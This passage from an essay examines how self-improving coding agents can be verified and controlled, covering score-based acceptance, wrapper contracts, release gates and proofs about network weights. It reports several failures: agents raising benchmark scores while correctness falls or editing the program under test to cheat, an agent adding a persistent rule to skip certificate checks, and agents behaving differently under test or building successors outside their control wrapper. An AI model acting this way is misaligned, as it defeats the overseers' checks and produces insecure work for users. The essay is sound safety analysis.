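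The acceptance check in the third step preserves only the ability to edit code, and a high score only gives an agent more chances to have offspring. Zhang and colleagues have a good reason for being so permissive, since a mediocre agent may have excellent descendants. But if a change raised the score by five points and removed a safety rule that the tests didn't cover, the changed agent would probably have more offspring than the original.

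The design also assumes that an agent that is better at programming will be better at improving itself. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, by Wenyi Wang, Piotr Piękos, Schmidhuber and others, questions this. An agent that solves 40 percent of the tasks but has descendants that reach 60 percent is a better parent than one that solves 50 percent and has descendants that do no better. As The Decoder's *A self-rewriting AI from KAUST revives Jürgen Schmidhuber’s vision* explains, the system therefore estimates how well all of an agent's descendants will perform. Using the small model GPT-5-mini, it solved 61.4 percent of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, more than the best human-designed agent with that model.

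*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) summarises a theorem from the same work. Under certain assumptions, an agent that knew the true value of this measure could simulate a Gödel machine. The real system has only estimates based on benchmark results, so it lacks the Gödel machine's guarantee. Even perfect estimates would only predict benchmark scores, which can rise while the true score falls, as in the earlier six-task example. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the scores used to accept updates rose while independently measured correctness fell.

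Later systems can rewrite more of themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a problem. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) continues the evolutionary approach. *Hyperagents* (2026) lets the Darwin Gödel Machine also edit the procedure that produces its modifications, a procedure people had previously written by hand.

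This can make mistakes persist. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno, who gave Hyperagents programming tasks involving websites with self-signed security certificates. Such certificates fail the usual checks, so the system added a standing instruction to skip certificate verification. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. Thompson's back door also survived a return to clean source code, but it was hidden in an executable, whereas this instruction was in the agent's own prompt, where a reviewer could have found it. The instruction could remain there because the acceptance check was based only on scores.

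### Constraints that hold whatever the model does

*VeriSEA*, an anonymous paper from March 2026, shows how to use proof even when an agent depends on a neural network that nobody understands. A language model writes the agent's program in Dafny. Each model call in the program has a contract, a precise condition that the model's output must satisfy. A wrapper checks each output against the contract and calls the model again if the output fails. If no attempt succeeds, the wrapper uses a fallback that Dafny has already verified.

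Suppose the vaccine-store agent asks a neural network for tomorrow's compressor schedule. The contract might say that power use never exceeds 5 kilowatts and that the freezer doesn't defrost if it defrosted today. The wrapper returns either a schedule that passed the check or a standard schedule that meets the same conditions, so the result always satisfies the contract. This argument doesn't mention the network's weights. In symbols, if θ stands for the weights, Φ for the conditions on the input and Ψ for the conditions on the output, the theorem is:

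for every θ and every x: Φ(x) ⇒ Ψ(x, f<sub>θ</sub>(x))

The designers can therefore retrain the network thousands of times without redoing the proof. In the paper's tests, the agents committed no violations and performed better than earlier agents. When the task was to add the annotations that Dafny needs to verify a program, 97.0 percent of the programs passed, compared with 86.9 percent for the best alternative. One constraint prevented the agent from changing the program itself, a way of cheating that researchers had seen in other agents.

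In a simulated airline's customer service, the agent completed 52.6 percent of the tasks using a small open model. It failed the rest without breaking the airline's formalised rules. A contract can guarantee that an agent won't give a forbidden refund, but whether the customer gets the right help still depends on the model.

Contracts like these also can't enforce hyperproperties, because the wrapper checks one output at a time. If a contract accepts several schedules, the network could leak a secret through which one it picks, as the email server did.

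*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) applies fixed constraints to Antahkarana, a system that keeps gaining new abilities. An action in Antahkarana can affect the outside world only if a control program has approved it and issued a single-use token for it. A checker examines all 291 reachable states of a simplified model of this mechanism and confirms that no action gets through without a token.

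The checker also has to catch deliberately broken versions of the model. In these versions, it found a way around the control program in four steps, an action after a shutdown order in eight, and a reused token in five. This requirement guards against failures like the one Fonseca and colleagues found, in which a verification tool reported success for every program. Over six further releases, Soni added memory, tool use and a self-improvement loop, and the original safety properties still held, unchanged. The full test suite grew from 122 tests to 563.

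The proof concerns a model of the system. To test whether the actual code matches the model, the developers replay recorded runs through the model and investigate any that it does not allow. The proof also shows only that the control program approved each action, not that it was right to do so.

Another of Soni's rules lets the system make its own policy stricter automatically but requires a human to approve any loosening. This works when refusing to act is safe, but for the vaccine store, a rule against running the compressor at night would count as stricter and could spoil the vaccine.

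### What proofs can say about learned weights

A neural network has an exact semantics, since it turns inputs into outputs by a definite series of arithmetic operations. Engineers could prove that a faster program performs the same arithmetic. But neither the arithmetic nor any source program specifies a goal. The weights come from training, which adjusts them until the network's outputs score well on many examples, not from compiling a precise statement of a goal such as "help the user and do no harm".

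One could treat the training procedure and its data as the source program and the weights as the compiled result. A proof would then show that the weights came from that procedure, which would help detect tampering. It wouldn't establish how the network responds to inputs unlike its training examples.

Another option is to prove that a new network behaves like the old one. Some changes preserve behaviour exactly. For any number x,

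3 × max(0, 2x) = 1.5 × max(0, 4x),

so doubling the weight before this common operation and halving the weight after it makes no difference. Compression, which makes a network smaller or cheaper to run, usually changes its outputs a little. For networks f and g, the natural standard is then approximate equivalence: |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε for every input x in some range.

An exact proof can divide the problem into cases, because the function max(0, z) is a straight line on each side of zero. Each case specifies which side applies at each neuron, so both networks become linear formulas and their largest difference is easy to calculate. But ten neurons can produce up to 1,024 cases, and 100 can produce up to about 10<sup>30</sup>. Good algorithms rule out many cases at once, but at worst the work still grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

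The alternative is to calculate how much each layer could magnify a difference. This is fast but can greatly overestimate the final difference. If each layer could double a difference, the bound after 30 layers is about a billion times the original difference, even if the real one is tiny. Both difficulties are severe for large language models because they have billions of weights.

Even a small ε may not preserve what the network does. Suppose a language model gives one word a score of 5.01 and another 5.00, and picks the higher. A change of 0.02 could reverse that choice, and every later word depends on it. Comparing the two networks on a sample of inputs may not be enough either. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, the networks could agree on 99.9 percent of requests and still disagree on every dangerous one.

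Equivalence is the wrong standard for further training, because the purpose of training is to change behaviour. Designers need to know that it improves some behaviour and leaves the rest alone, but they can't fully specify "the rest". Pu and colleagues cite evidence that even harmless training data can weaken a model's safety, and that skills an agent accumulates can impair its performance. They also find that studies of systems that reuse a revised improvement procedure have focused more on gains in ability than on whether constraints and human oversight survive.

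### Is it enough to prove the shell and measure the rest?

These results suggest dividing the work between proof and testing. Engineers would prove that the surrounding code enforces certain fixed constraints, whatever the weights are, and test whether the learned part is useful and behaves well within those constraints. Soni's system already works roughly this way. Its control mechanism has machine-checked invariants, and its self-improvement loop uses measurements to decide whether to accept a new model. In one experiment, the loop raised a small model's accuracy on new questions from 20 to 70 percent and rejected a candidate that had only become more confident.

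Those who think this is enough can argue that a theorem that holds for every setting of the weights also holds after every retraining, so risk from the learned part can't accumulate into a violation of the constraints. The Löbian obstacle doesn't arise as long as the proven wrapper stays fixed. If engineers want to replace the wrapper, proofs now take little enough work that they can verify a new one. Bad measurements would then make the system somewhat less useful, but even a poor model still couldn't do anything the constraints forbid. For an agent that issues refunds or controls a compressor, people can probably write down most of the serious harms.

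The argument against relying on a wrapper to check an agent's actions is that more general agents need much looser constraints. An agent that writes software has to be able to write almost any program, and one that advises people has to be able to say almost anything. A wrapper could require that the software compile and never disable certificate checks, but only if someone had thought of those rules first. A series of actions might also lead to a bad outcome even if each one is acceptable. And an agent that can run programs on other machines might build a successor outside the wrapper.

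People would then have to rely on measurement to detect whatever the constraints miss, and measurement is least reliable when the stakes are highest. Tests can't show that a very rare failure won't happen, and an agent that can tell when it is being tested could behave differently afterwards. A proof about the shell doesn't solve this problem if the harmful behaviour consists of permitted outputs.

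I would expect the division to work for agents with a narrow set of actions and harms that a program can recognise.
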